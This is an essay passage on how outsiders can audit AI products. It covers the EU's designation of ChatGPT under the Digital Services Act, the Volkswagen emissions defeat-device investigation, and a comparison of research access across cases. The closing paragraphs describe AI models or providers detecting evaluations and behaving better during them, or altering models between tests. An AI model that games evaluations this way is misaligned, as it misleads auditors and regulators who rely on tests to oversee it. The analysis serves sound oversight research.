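The DSA will soon apply directly to an AI product. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI, for example on how often ChatGPT sends readers to the news sites it draws on.

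It is less clear whether researchers can study ordinary conversations. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Even then, OpenAI would probably object to a request for the model's activations or weights on trade secret grounds. Article 40 is therefore more likely to help researchers study how people use ChatGPT than how the model works.

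### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly. Diesels in Europe were emitting far more nitrogen oxides, which are linked to asthma and other lung disease, on the road than the limits allowed. Diesels sold in the United States had passed stricter tests, so the ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure some of them in ordinary driving, for about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

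For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) checked three cars for fault codes and found none. They then fitted each car with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust, and drove it over five routes in California that covered motorways, cities and hills. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. California's certification laboratory tested two of the cars on rollers, using the official driving cycle.

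| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills | Not tested |

The road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so the Volkswagens' road results should, if anything, have been better. The engineers didn't name the manufacturers in their report or accuse anyone, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

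Staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attended the team's presentation of its findings in San Diego in spring 2014, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but regulators tested the cars again and the excess emissions persisted. The regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device".

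Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, it used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. The car ran its emission controls fully when these signals matched the test, but reduced their effectiveness on the road. The software was in about half a million cars in the United States, and Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* gives the worldwide recall as 11 million.

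The university team never saw the source code. They needed a working car and measurements in conditions the software didn't recognise as a test. Their results showed that something was wrong but not why. It took regulators with the power to block sales to get the explanation. In 2017 other researchers, led by Moritz Contag, extracted the software from Volkswagen's engine computers and located the code responsible.

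Volkswagen also couldn't alter the cars while the team was driving them, because it could update a car's software only when the owner brought the car in. In its 2017 guilty plea, it admitted that it had installed a refined version of the test recognition on existing cars during maintenance.

### How the cases compare

| | Creative Cloud | Social media data | Volkswagen's diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
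| Who held the product | The customer, apart from server features | The platform | The owner |
| What the vendor could change or withdraw | The licence, the price and the supported versions | The price, the terms and the research tools | The software, when the car came in for service |
| What the law gave outsiders | EU rights to observe and test, which subscribers kept | An EU right to request data, with no internal data released by mid-September 2026 | No new access, but EU regulators added road tests in 2017 |

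If cloud-only AI follows the social media cases, a developer can end research access quickly, the replacement access will favour approved institutions, and a legal remedy will arrive years later. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service and the disputes over evaluators' contracts fit this pattern. It was hard to predict from Creative Cloud, because Adobe continuously controlled updates and permission to use the programs, but the programs stayed on customers' disks.

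However, the comparison with Twitter is too pessimistic about basic testing. Academic access was a sideline for Twitter, whereas AI developers earn money by selling answers through their APIs. A developer that charged researchers 2,000 times as much would have to charge other customers the same or find a way to tell the two groups apart. AI researchers can also use open-weight models to study many questions, while researchers studying Twitter's users had no downloadable substitute.

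Volkswagen's case is more encouraging about what outsiders can learn from a product's behaviour alone. An auditor of a cloud model can similarly open ordinary accounts, send realistic requests and compare the answers with the developer's published results. But the car's exhaust went straight into the testers' own instruments, whereas an AI provider receives every request before answering it and can treat suspected tests differently. The provider can also change the model between requests.

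Regulators could also keep testing the same cars during the more than two years between the road tests and Volkswagen's admission. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 after 16 months. If outsiders had found a similar discrepancy in GPT-5 at launch and their investigation took as long, they would lose access to the model about a year before they finished, unless OpenAI kept it available. The engineers also had a legal limit to measure against, whereas AI developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

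The official testers in California had the car itself and were still misled, because its software detected the test. A downloaded AI model can likewise detect an evaluation and behave better during it. But its holder can at least vary the test as often as necessary on an unchanging copy, and look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test.
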